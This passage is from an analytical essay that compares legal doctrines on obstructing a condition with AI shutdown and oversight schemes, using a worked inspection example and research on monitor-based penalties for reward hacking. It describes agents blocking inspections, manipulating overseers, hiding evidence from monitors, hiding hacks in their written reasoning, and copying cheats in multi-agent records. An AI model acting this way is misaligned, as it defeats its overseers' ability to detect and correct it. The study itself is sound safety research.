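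Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variation on the example, the person's version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she sees only the first digit, the agent asks about every piece of code and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the average rises to 4/3, but the agent runs one type of code without asking. Telling the agent less or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. A single additional message can change an agent that always waits into one that almost never does.

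If the person ignores what a request implies about the agent's information, telling her more can lower the payoff, which gives the agent an incentive to keep her less informed. These results assume a single round, free feedback, a rational person and a shared payoff. Under those assumptions, an agent that acts alone is doing what the person would have chosen in advance. But Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so a higher payoff might not justify giving up control.

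Waiting can also put an agent at a disadvantage if other agents do not wait. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would defer on their own still defer when they interact. Two rival countries might each have a system that would normally wait for human approval. If each system expects the other to act first, both may act without approval.

### Learning when to ask

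Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an agent that learns from experience when to ask, instead of reasoning about what people want. At each step, a trained system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to play, which means going ahead with the action, or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

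Their first theorem is that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human does not lose. The theorem requires the game to be a potential game, which means there is a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected score whenever that player changes its own policy. The human's score is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. The theorem also requires the ask-burden assumption, which is that this extra term does not fall when the agent plays instead of asking. If the agent gains by playing, Φ rises by the same amount. The human's score changes by that rise plus the change in the extra term, so it cannot fall.

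This result depends mostly on the conditions. In the original example, an agent that knew of a fault scored 10 by avoiding the inspection, while the evaluators lost 20, so that game cannot meet both conditions. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as requirements for designers to meet. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any pair of policies is completely safe, there is a safe pair that keeps the total of these small penalties as low as possible, and neither player can lower it further by safely changing its own policy.

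But the players may not find that pair. Suppose a job has a 40% chance of being faulty, a faulty job lowers the payoff by 20, asking and overseeing each lower it by 1, and oversight prevents all the harm.

| | Evaluators trust | Evaluators oversee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −8 | −9 |
| Agent asks | −9 | −2 |

The result is best when the agent asks and the evaluators oversee. But if the evaluators trust, the agent loses a point by asking, and if the agent plays, the evaluators lose a point by overseeing. Playing and trusting is therefore also an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Independent learners in a potential game will approach an equilibrium, but it could be this worse one.

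The theory also gives an upper limit on how much oversight can reduce task performance. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the system's own plan, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 10. If the two players' rewards differ slightly, the first theorem holds only approximately. When each reward can differ from the shared one by up to 0.1 per step, an agent that gains by playing could make the human lose as much as 40.

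Both of the paper's experiments reached the good equilibrium. In the first, the researchers added lava to a grid after a system had learned an efficient route through it. The simulated human could only choose a random action that avoided immediate danger. The share of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up using oversight on about 28% of steps.

The second experiment used 144 tasks in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or smart locks, and the user's instructions leave out something important. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model separately learned the roles of agent and human. On held-out tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model in the human role oversaw 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the reward already penalises the dangerous steps,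 but not that a busy person would respond as reliably or that designers could identify those steps in advance.

### Requests that nobody acts on

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how an agent and a human can fail to coordinate even though they share a reward. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. It can sense whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator cannot. The grab is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The robot is unsure of her priorities and assigns a 50% chance to her wanting it to stop if the bracket were broken. Asking lowers the reward by 100, and overseeing does not lower it.

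The operator thinks a broken bracket is 30% likely, so the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her on average. If she does not treat a request as evidence of danger, she will let the grab go ahead even when the robot asks. The robot expects this, and asking would lower its payoff, so it grabs the item without asking, although it knows the bracket is broken.

If the robot and the operator both understand that it asks only when the bracket is broken, she stops it when it asks. The robot should then ask whenever the chance that she would want it to stop exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, however rare broken brackets are. An operator who ignores what the request implies will intervene only if she already thinks a broken bracket is more than 430/1,270, or about 34%, likely. The avoidable accidents happen when the first threshold is met but the second is not. The running case has the same problem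 if the chance of a fault is 30%. An average job is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so evaluators who infer nothing from a request would let the job through.

Over repeated rounds the operator can learn from accidents. In Tong's example, nine in ten grabs from a broken shelf end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, and no grabs from a sound shelf do, so she can infer from a single accident that the bracket is broken. The robot can also ask in a round when it knows she will not intervene, so that she takes its later requests seriously. This is better than never asking if the chance that she would want it to stop exceeds the 12% threshold divided by γ, the weight on each later round. The exact thresholds assume two types of operator and two states of the shelf, with the type independent of the state. Tong has not worked out the best policy over many rounds, or what happens when one round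 changes the physical situation in the next.

### Ranking deference above the task

The agents so far defer only when they expect to gain by it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead makes deference an objective in its own right and ranks it above the task. The agent has five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for approval instead of acting alone or shutting itself down.
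2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say nothing false.
4. Avoid actions that change which options remain open, compared with doing nothing.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights that keep the task from outweighing the safety objectives. In the running case, the task is worth between −20 and 20. If any breach of the fourth objective carries the full penalty of 1, weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then adds 83 and acting alone subtracts 83, a difference of 166, while the task can change the total by at most 40. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain that its job is sound and knows that the evaluators often make mistakes.

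Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy for such an agent meets four of the five shutdown requirements set out by Soares and colleagues, however the private information is divided. The remaining requirement concerns the agents it builds and needs more than one round. An agent that always waits might still be of little use. If the evaluators in the running case decided at random, deferring would be worth −1, and this agent would defer anyway. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. To guarantee that people do not lose on average, the paper also assumes that shutdown does no harm on average and that the overseer is vigilant, in Carey and Everitt's sense.

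The third objective is also weaker than it might seem, because an agent that sends no message has said nothing false and so gets the full score for truthfulness. If the agent knows that the inspector's gauge is broken, its main reason to tell the inspector comes from the task, which ranks last among its objectives.

Another theorem covers many rounds, imperfectly learned objectives and new agents that inherit the same values. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, and the limit rises in proportion to the errors in the agent's objectives and planning. But the conditions are very demanding. The safety margins must exceed a quantity that grows with the weight the agent puts on the future. The definitions allow this only if the agent values each round at less than a ninth of the one before, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that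 plan far ahead. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds also requires the task's expected value, even in the worst safe situation, to be at least the most it can yield in one round.

The guarantees no longer apply if somebody overwrites the agent's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. An inspector could feasibly establish that a modified agent is safe for a limited number of steps, but not that it will remain safe afterwards.

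## Legal rules and formal schemes compared

The table applies six schemes to the running case. It assumes that the evaluators catch every agent that blocks an inspection, never misjudge a job, and lose 20 on each faulty job that goes through. "Gain from care" is what the agent gains by cutting the chance of a fault from 40% to 20%, before subtracting any effort this takes.

| Scheme | Score if the agent allows the inspection | Score if it blocks | Gain from care | What someone must detect or estimate | Allow / block if the agent knows of a fault |
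|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 9 | 0 | Nothing | 0 / 9, so it blocks |
| Inspection treated as failed | 6 | −1 | 2 | Who blocked it | 0 / −1, so it allows |
| Inspection scored at its expected result | 6 | 5 | 2 | Who blocked it, and the chance of a fault | 0 / 5, so it blocks |
| Compensation of the evaluators' loss | 6 | 1 | 2 | Who blocked it, and the size of the loss | 0 / −11, so it allows |
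| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 0 | What the agent would have scored without a stop | 10 / 9, so it allows |
| Off-switch game | 6 | −3 | 2 | What people want, and how often they make mistakes | 0 / −21, so it allows |

The off-switch row includes the 1 point that blocking takes off the score, which is not part of the original game. In the compensation row, the agent owes the actual loss. If it owed the average loss of 8 instead, an agent that knew of a fault would get 1 by blocking and 0 by allowing the inspection, so it would block.

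The scores are best compared within a row, because designers can add points to a program's calculation without making anyone better off. The gap between the scores for allowing and blocking shows how much extra incentive to block a scheme can withstand. Utility indifference and scoring the inspection at its expected result both cancel the gross gain of 4 exactly, which leaves a gap of only 1. Under either scheme, the agent would block if doing so brought a side benefit of more than 1 point. The other three schemes have gaps of 5 or more.

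Without a rule, the agent blocks the inspection and every job goes through, so it gains nothing from working carefully. Under utility indifference, the agent lets the inspector in but still has no motive to work carefully. Under the other four schemes, it takes the extra care if doing so requires less than 2 points of effort.

The assumption of perfect detection favours the legal remedies. The detection rates calculated earlier apply to an agent that has not checked its work. An agent that knows of a fault expects 0 from the inspection, so it has less to lose by blocking and is harder to deter.

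| Remedy | Detection rate needed if the agent has not checked its work | Detection rate needed if it knows of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the inspection as failed | Above 30% | Above 90% |
| Score it at its expected result | Above 75% | No rate is enough |
| Compensation for the actual loss | Above 37.5% | Above 45% |

Compensation works best against agents that know of a fault, because a blocker whose job was faulty loses 20 points under it but only 10 if the inspection is treated as failed. This advantage disappears if a faulty job does the evaluators little harm.

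### Where each scheme acts

Legal remedies act after the obstruction and reduce its value to the agent. Utility indifference acts in advance and raises the value of submitting to the inspection from 6 to 10. The off-switch game changes what the agent values, so a faulty job that goes through counts as −20 instead of 10.

The difference also shows in how inspections change the agent's expected score. Without inspections, the agent would score 10 under the legal remedies, so inspections lower its expected score by 4. It would also score 10 under utility indifference, but there inspections make no difference. In the off-switch game it would score −2, so inspections raise its expected score by 8.

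These three cases correspond to an argument in *The Veto Variable*. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, the possibility that people will overrule it reduces what it can expect to achieve. The paper calls this reduction a discount. In the running case, the discount is 4 points (a 40% chance of a stop times the 10 points the agent would lose), which is also the gross gain from obstruction. As long as the discount exists, the agent has an incentive to make people less likely to use their veto. It could do this without tampering with the off switch, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge.

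A legal remedy leaves the discount in place and penalises certain ways of avoiding it. Suppose the agent can lose 0.3 points by charming the inspector, who then stops 30% of jobs instead of 40%. Its expected score rises from 6 to 6.7. No inspection is missing, so none of the three legal remedies applies. Under utility indifference, the agent would only lose the 0.3 points. In the off-switch game, its score would fall to 3.7 because some faulty jobs would go through.

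The argument shows which way the incentive points but not how strong it is, and the paper concedes that researchers disagree about how common agents with settled goals are. The incentive reverses if an agent is unsure of its objective and the conditions required by the off-switch game hold. It can also reverse if an agent is sure of its objective but expects its overseers to catch its mistakes.

Economists have counterparts for two of these approaches. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that a party who wants to change a contract usually has to pay the other side to agree. An advanced AI system might also have to be "bought out" before it accepted a new reward function, and the paper cites the work on utility indifference as an attempt to do this. It also discusses selling a firm to the agent who runs it, so that the agent receives all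 the profits and bears all the losses. The equivalent for a robot is to give it people's true utility function, which is close to the shared payoff in the off-switch game.

Compensation is a partial form of selling the firm. An agent that pays 20 for a faulty job still keeps the 10 it scored for getting the job through, so the job is worth −10 to it, compared with −20 in the off-switch game.

### Section 162 and the shutdown button

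The two paragraphs of section 162 match two of Soares and colleagues' requirements for shutdown. In the official translation published by the German Federal Ministry of Justice, the paragraph on preventing a condition applies to the party "to whose detriment" the condition would work, and the paragraph on bringing one about applies to the party who would benefit.

Suppose the condition is that somebody presses the button. If shutdown scores too low, the agent, like the first party, has a reason to prevent a press. If shutdown scores too high, the agent, like the second party, has a reason to cause one.

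Neither paragraph of the German rule applies to a party with no interest in the condition, and utility indifference is meant to put the agent in that position. The German rule leaves the party's interest in place and reverses the result if the party interferes, whereas utility indifference removes the interest, so there should be nothing to reverse.

Section 162 applies only to a party that acts in bad faith, so it would not cover an agent that brings about a stop by honestly reporting a fault in its own work. The usual requirement that an agent should not try to cause shutdown makes no exception for good faith. Thorstad drops this requirement because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

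Finkenauer notes that where a legal code contains only the rule against prevention, courts have evidently recognised the other rule as well, and a French reform draft of 2005 included both. Both rules are worth keeping for AI agents, because an agent that scores well when stopped could plant a fault to get itself stopped. A good-faith exception would let the agent report a real fault but not create one.

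### What a duty to cooperate adds

Mackay obstructed the trial merely by not digging a proper face. An indifferent agent might obstruct an inspection in the same way if the inspection required it to give up half a point to set out its records.

| Scheme | Score if the agent sets out the records | Score if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 9.5 | 10 |
| Duty to cooperate, with a missing inspection treated as failed | 5.5 | 0 |
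| Off-switch game | 5.5 | −2 |

An indifferent agent does nothing, and the job goes ahead without an inspection. A duty to cooperate makes this omission a breach, so the evaluators can penalise it.

The closest counterpart in the work on corrigibility is the requirement that an agent tend to repair broken safety measures. Some later work omits this requirement. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause a press. Thorstad also sets aside the requirements to repair safety measures and not to deceive. An agent could meet Thornley's two requirements and still leave an inspector's broken gauge unrepaired.

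*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes duties in place of indifference. The agent would prefer that nobody press the button, but it would have a duty not to interfere with a press and a duty to comply with one. Designers would no longer have to balance the two outcomes exactly, but they would have to train the duties into the system. They would also have to specify the duties precisely, because the agent would have a motive to look for loopholes. Neither duty would require the agent to set out its records, so a designer who wanted that would have to add a third.

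### Law as a model for designing agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. The people who write either one cannot foresee or describe every circumstance. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A worker paid per box will walk round it, because she knows that a court might make her pay for the vase, that her employer might dismiss her, and that she would feel guilty. Law and custom supply the terms that the contract left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on such outside norms, because no reward function will be complete.

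One of their examples is close to the prevention doctrine. A worker can expect not to have to finish the job if her employer locks her out. As in Mackay v Dick, the party that obstructs the work is the one that ordered it. They do not give a legal counterpart for a worker who locks out the employer.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest treating an agent's willingness to accept correction as evidence of its alignment. A badly aligned robot loses more from correction than a well aligned one, so a robot that often asks for human input may be better aligned. The disclosure argument has the same structure, since agents with sound jobs let the inspector in. They warn that a robot could defeat a simple count of its requests by asking only when it had little to lose. In the running case, an agent could invite the inspector to every job it knew was sound and block the rest.

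Later writers have mostly used law to tell AI systems what to do. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) treats law as a record of how people communicate their goals, and focuses less on its use as a deterrent. Legal standards, such as the duty to manage another person's money in that person's interests, let people apply a general expectation to cases that nobody foresaw. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents to obey human laws. By 2026 the idea had attracted enough interest for a workshop, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 authors.

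*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes a passage from the 2025 proposal about the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. This law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law, partly so that the people they act for do not profit unjustly by leaving others to bear the harm. The rule is aimed at profits from wrongdoing that go to those people, whereas the agent in the running case acts for its own score.

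*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use law. Designers can make AI systems comply with legal rules, teach them legal methods of interpretation, or borrow legal structures to solve problems of trust and control. The paper's examples of borrowed structures include limits on an agent's authority, the duty of loyalty, and shareholders' rights to information and control. Rules about preventing a condition would belong in this group, but the paper does not include them among its examples.

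The comparisons with incomplete contracts, buyouts, selling the firm and the law of agency therefore come from the literature. The match between section 162 and the shutdown requirements does not, nor does the comparison of legal remedies with utility indifference using the same figures. These last two are similarities between rules that different people wrote for different purposes, and nobody has proved that a result about one rule carries over to the other.

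*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that law and alignment are "isomorphic", meaning that they have the same structure and methods from one may well work in the other. The running case gives some reason for caution. Treating the inspection as failed and utility indifference both stop the agent from blocking, but a designer who replaced the first with the second would remove the agent's motive to work carefully.

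### Where the analogy breaks down

Mackay could argue his case before the House of Lords, but he could not change how its judges reasoned. Contract law assumes that disputes will be decided by someone neither party can manipulate. An AI agent may be able to influence the evaluators who decide whether it obstructed them, or even the program that computes its score. Suppose the evaluators catch 40% of agents that block an inspection and treat those inspections as failed. Blocking is then worth 5 to the agent, less than allowing the inspection, so it allows it. If hiding its tracks halves the detection rate and lowers its payoff by half a point, blocking is worth 6.5 and the rule no longer deters it.

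An agent with good intentions may still manipulate its overseers. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent that only a few people can overrule and whose goal is the total welfare of a large population. If ten overseers act for ten million people, manipulating them directly affects only a millionth of the population. An agent that just adds up welfare may accept this small harm in order to be left alone. The argument fails if the agent's goal forbids manipulating anyone or counts the loss of honest oversight as a harm to everyone, or if the agent values oversight because it expects to make mistakes.

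The same paper distinguishes influence of this kind from earned trust. When an agent earns trust by doing good work, people may have less reason to stop it, but they still see its work accurately. An agent has captured them if it changes what they see, regardless of how good its work is. According to the paper, though, people may be unable to tell the two apart once they can no longer judge the agent's work. Courts face a milder form of this problem when a case depends on technical evidence, but they can hear an expert for each side.

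Contracts also depend on agreement, whereas an AI agent usually hasn't agreed to anything. This lets the designer write all the terms, but it also removes two ways of correcting flawed ones. Two companies can negotiate over a test that one of them finds unworkable. If they forget to mention records, a judge can consider what they must have meant, whereas a program that computes scores applies the rule as written.

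The people governed by legal rules also have other reasons to comply. Suppose a contractor who is known to have blocked an inspection loses future work worth 4 points. Scoring the blocked inspection at its expected result then deters the contractor if the evaluators catch more than 37.5% of blockers. A program that only maximizes its score has no reputation to lose, so the evaluators must catch more than 75%. A legal remedy that has worked well for centuries may therefore owe much of its success to motives that a designer has not reproduced.

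Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that outside penalties will be hard to transfer to AI systems, but that guilt may have a natural counterpart. A designer could have the agent count it as a loss whenever it predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful. This would in effect move the legal rule inside the agent. The rule would then depend on the agent's predictions, much as the off-switch game depends on the agent's beliefs about what people want.

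Kolt and colleagues raise related doubts about applying human law to AI systems. Legislators have usually assumed that people have limited abilities and that the state will enforce the rules only in part. Concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to software, which is a problem for any rule that depends on bad faith. An AI system might also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. One remedy they discuss is an agent that accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct instead of only trying to avoid sanctions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats it as an open question whether, and why, AI agents should obey the law.

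### Choosing a scheme

Legal remedies are the obvious choice for companies and human contractors, because nobody can edit what they want. A late inspection is best if the job has not gone out. If it has, and the evaluators can prove deliberate obstruction, they can treat the inspection as failed. Scoring at the expected result suits cases where accidents are common and agents cannot check their own work first. Compensation works well if faulty jobs do serious harm that the evaluators can measure.

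Utility indifference suits software whose score the designers control, particularly when they have little chance of detecting obstruction. It is better for an emergency stop than for routine inspections, which are partly meant to encourage careful work. Its effect on care matters less for an emergency stop because people rarely use one.

The off-switch game fits an assistant that is still learning what its users want and whose users are good at judging its proposals. It gives the agent a reason to work carefully and to cooperate with inspections. But it is a poor basis for an emergency stop, for the reasons Carey gives.

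Designers can also combine schemes by treating a blocked inspection as failed when they catch the agent, and by giving some compensation for a job that an inspection stops. An agent that knows of a fault will then allow the inspection if the compensation is at least 9 − 10*d*, where *d* is the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Score needed for a stopped job | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0.2 |
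| 50% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 2 |

For every additional ten percentage points of blockers the evaluators catch, the designers can lower the score for a stopped job by 1 point, which adds 0.2 points to the agent's gain from careful work. If careful work takes 1 point of effort, as in the earlier example, the agent will do it once the evaluators catch more than 40% of blockers.

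## Applying the rule in training and checking that it works

Language models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring attempts at a task more likely. To keep models from benefiting from obstruction, a designer can use a classifier or second model as a monitor to flag suspected cheating, then lower the score of every flagged attempt. This applies a legal remedy to training and, as in law, it depends on detecting the misconduct.

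### The objection to penalties

Soares and colleagues object that a penalty gives an agent a reason to look for conduct the penalty doesn't cover. They compare using such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because its heating coil burns the bread.

In the running case, suppose the evaluators catch every agent that blocks an inspection and treat the inspection as failed. Blocking is then worth −1. But if the agent can stop the inspection in a way the rule doesn't mention, and loses only 2 points by doing so, it gets 8 instead of the 6 it would get by allowing the inspection. The rule has to cover every method that takes less than 4 points off the score to deter an agent that hasn't checked its work, and every method that takes off less than 10 to deter one that knows of a fault.

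Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that deliberately searches for gaps. Reinforcement learning can find the same gaps without such an agent, because it tries many variations and strengthens whichever score best, including any that the monitor fails to flag. Researchers can therefore test the objection on models too small to plan much.

### Punishing an attempt and dropping it

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran such a test on Qwen3-4B, a small language model with downloadable weights. They built three training environments that allow reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In the first, the model solves programming problems and can overwrite the tests that grade its program. In the second, it answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis,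 which is wrong half the time. It gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. In the third, it writes short biographies, and the scoring gives so much weight to detail that inventing facts raises the score. They trained every version ten times with different random seeds, because the same set-up can lead to hacking in some runs and not others.

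The experiments used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge is a larger language model that reads its answers. The experiments also compared three ways of using the monitor's rating of how suspicious an attempt looks. A graded penalty takes more off the attempt's score as the rating rises. A threshold penalty takes off a fixed amount once the rating passes a set level. The third method drops flagged attempts from training.

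For each problem, the model made 16 attempts, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A penalised attempt stays in the group with a low score, so training makes it less likely. Dropping an attempt instead removes it from the group, so its score has no influence on what the model learns.

The table shows the difference in the running example, where an agent that allows the inspection scores 6 on average. The penalty treats a blocked inspection as a failed one.

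| Share of blocked inspections that the monitor flags | Average score for blocking, with the penalty | Average score for the blocked inspections left after dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 0 | 9 |
| 100% | −1 | None left |

With the penalty, training discourages blocking once the monitor flags more than 30% of cases, as the detection formula predicts. Dropping the flagged cases from training never discourages blocking. The cases the monitor misses still score 9, so the agent keeps learning to block, but more slowly. Even if the monitor catches every case, the agent learns neither to block nor to avoid blocking.

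Dropping flagged attempts puts less pressure on the agent to avoid being flagged than penalizing them does, because a flag doesn't lower its score. It also avoids penalizing honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake. Both methods depend on the monitor's flags. Decoupled approval doesn't, but it needs a supervisor who can judge actions that the agent never carries out.

### How the penalties performed

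In the coding environment, most runs with a threshold penalty still ended in reward hacking. The models trained with a judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with a probe solved slightly fewer. A model trained in the same environment without the loophole did much better than either group.

The size of the penalty doesn't explain this. A program that passes its tests scores 3, plus 0.5 for running at all, so a successful hack scores 3.5. The penalty was 3, which left a flagged hack with 0.5, the same score as a program that runs but gives wrong answers. This is equivalent to treating a blocked inspection as a failed one. Wong and colleagues calculated the expected scores for a monitor that is right 90% of the time and errs at random. A hack would score 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. When hacking first took hold, the model was solving about 35% of problems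 honestly, so an honest attempt would average 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the penalty for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, an honest attempt scores higher than a hack on average when the monitor's accuracy exceeds 82.5%.

The researchers simulated monitors of this kind by flipping some of the correct labels at random. The results followed the arithmetic fairly well, and simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, so a model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors. In three runs with one judge, the judge's accuracy on the model's answers dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in the training, dropped by between 30% and 34% on the same answers.

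The detection formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but training against a monitor lowered it in these runs. This supports Soares and colleagues on the point that matters most for the formula. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that fixed benchmarks and one-off patches are not enough, since models and their evaluators adapt to each other.

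Light penalties did not stop hacking at all, while heavier penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed more of it. But when the researchers set the weight of the graded penalty to twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of the runs degenerated: the model's rate of correct answers fell below half that of the untrained model. Only 12 of the project's 670 runs degenerated, all of them in the coding environment.

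A graded penalty has this effect because it also falls on honest work that looks a little suspicious. Suppose honest jobs in the running case look 30% suspicious on average and the full penalty is 20, twice the score for a job that goes through. Honest work is then worth 6 − 0.3 × 20 = 0, and the agent would score the same by handing in nothing. In the experiment, with the penalty at double weight, the average penalty was from the start close to the reward for a correct answer.

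### Where dropping worked

When a probe flagged the attempts, dropping them prevented training from changing the model in ways that weakened the probe. Some models still hacked in cases the probe would have missed from the beginning. When a judge flagged the attempts, dropping them worked no better than penalizing them.

The researchers also tried dropping with perfect labels, so that no hack stayed in training, but four runs in ten still ended in hacking. Their labels counted an attempt as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and also failed to solve the problem. Attempts that overwrote the tests but contained a correct solution stayed in training and scored highly, so the model went on learning to overwrite tests. In terms of the causal definitions of influence, the labels caught only attempts that changed the finding, when they should have caught any attempt that interfered with the inspection.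 A penalty can make up for some of this by teaching the model that the flagged conduct is bad, but dropping teaches it nothing about that conduct.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six in ten on a set that the model could already solve about half the time. When hacking occurred on the easier set, it began about 70 steps later. This may be because an agent that usually does good work has little to gain from blocking. In the running case, the gross gain from blocking is 10 times the chance of a fault.

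Wong and colleagues then combined what they had learned, making the monitors more sensitive and replacing some hard problems with easier ones. With probes, they dropped flagged attempts, and with judges, they kept the penalty but used a more capable judge. The table compares the results with those from training without a monitor.

| Environment | Monitor | Change in the rate of hacking | Change in performance |
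|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe, with dropping | −22.4 percentage points | −1.2 percentage points |
| Medical chat | Judge, with a penalty | −23.2 percentage points | None |
| Biographies | Probe, with dropping | −9 percentage points | Total score down from 1.46 to 1.36 |
| Biographies | Judge, with a penalty | −86.2 percentage points | Total score down from 1.46 to 1.25 |

The judge in the medical environment came closest to full success. It reduced hacking to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. That rate was above zero, since even the untrained model sometimes agreed with a wrong diagnosis. In the biographies, dropping made the probe slightly less effective than a penalty would have. The researchers conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the environment.

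So the objection to penalties is partly right. Penalties did reduce hacking in several settings, as Soares and colleagues would have accepted, but they also created pressure to avoid the monitor, even for honest models. In one run the model never hacked, but the monitor flagged about 60% of its attempts at first and almost none by the end, because the model had learned to look innocent. These results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, and larger models might respond quite differently.

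### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

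In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, though a single pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

If a monitor read only the reasoning and caught every hack mentioned there, its detection rate would have fallen from about 89% to about 64%. In the running case, the detection threshold for deterring an agent that has not checked its work is 75% under a rule that only takes back the gain from blocking, so the rule would deter that agent at the higher rate but not at the lower one. Evaluators who looked only at the reasoning would also have thought that the penalty was working.

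### Cheats that other agents can see

A rule that denies a cheating agent any benefit may still fail to protect the evaluators if other agents learn from the attempt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade the agents to work around the tests and told them to report any problem they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record.

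In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission before it entered the record. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Some might have cheated anyway, but this 34% share is far above the rate for agents working alone.

Enforcement still made some difference, since agents copied a cheat less often when the record labelled it rejected than when it labelled it accepted. Copying also fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. That is a weak deterrent, given that every agent could read about the penalty.

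Vaid offers two explanations for why cheats spread. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited the label when they explained their choice. The record also shows them a method that works, whatever the label. A penalty can cancel the permission, but the method stays in the record unless somebody deletes it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

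Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record had no labels, a message from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

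### Comparing scores with and without the chance to interfere

A designer who has trained an agent under one of these rules needs to know whether the agent still benefits from obstructing its evaluators. The most direct check is to run the agent in two versions of the same environment, one where it can interfere with the evaluation and one where it can't, and compare its scores. If the rule works, the agent scores no higher when it can interfere.

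The comparison should include jobs with faults the evaluators already know about, because an average over all jobs can hide the problem. The table shows the most an agent in the running case can gain from being able to block.

| Rule | Gain if the agent has not checked its work | Gain if it knows of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 9 |
| Inspection scored at its expected result, all blockers caught | 0 | 5 |
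| Inspection treated as failed, half of blockers caught | 0 | 4 |
| Inspection treated as failed, all blockers caught | 0 | 0 |

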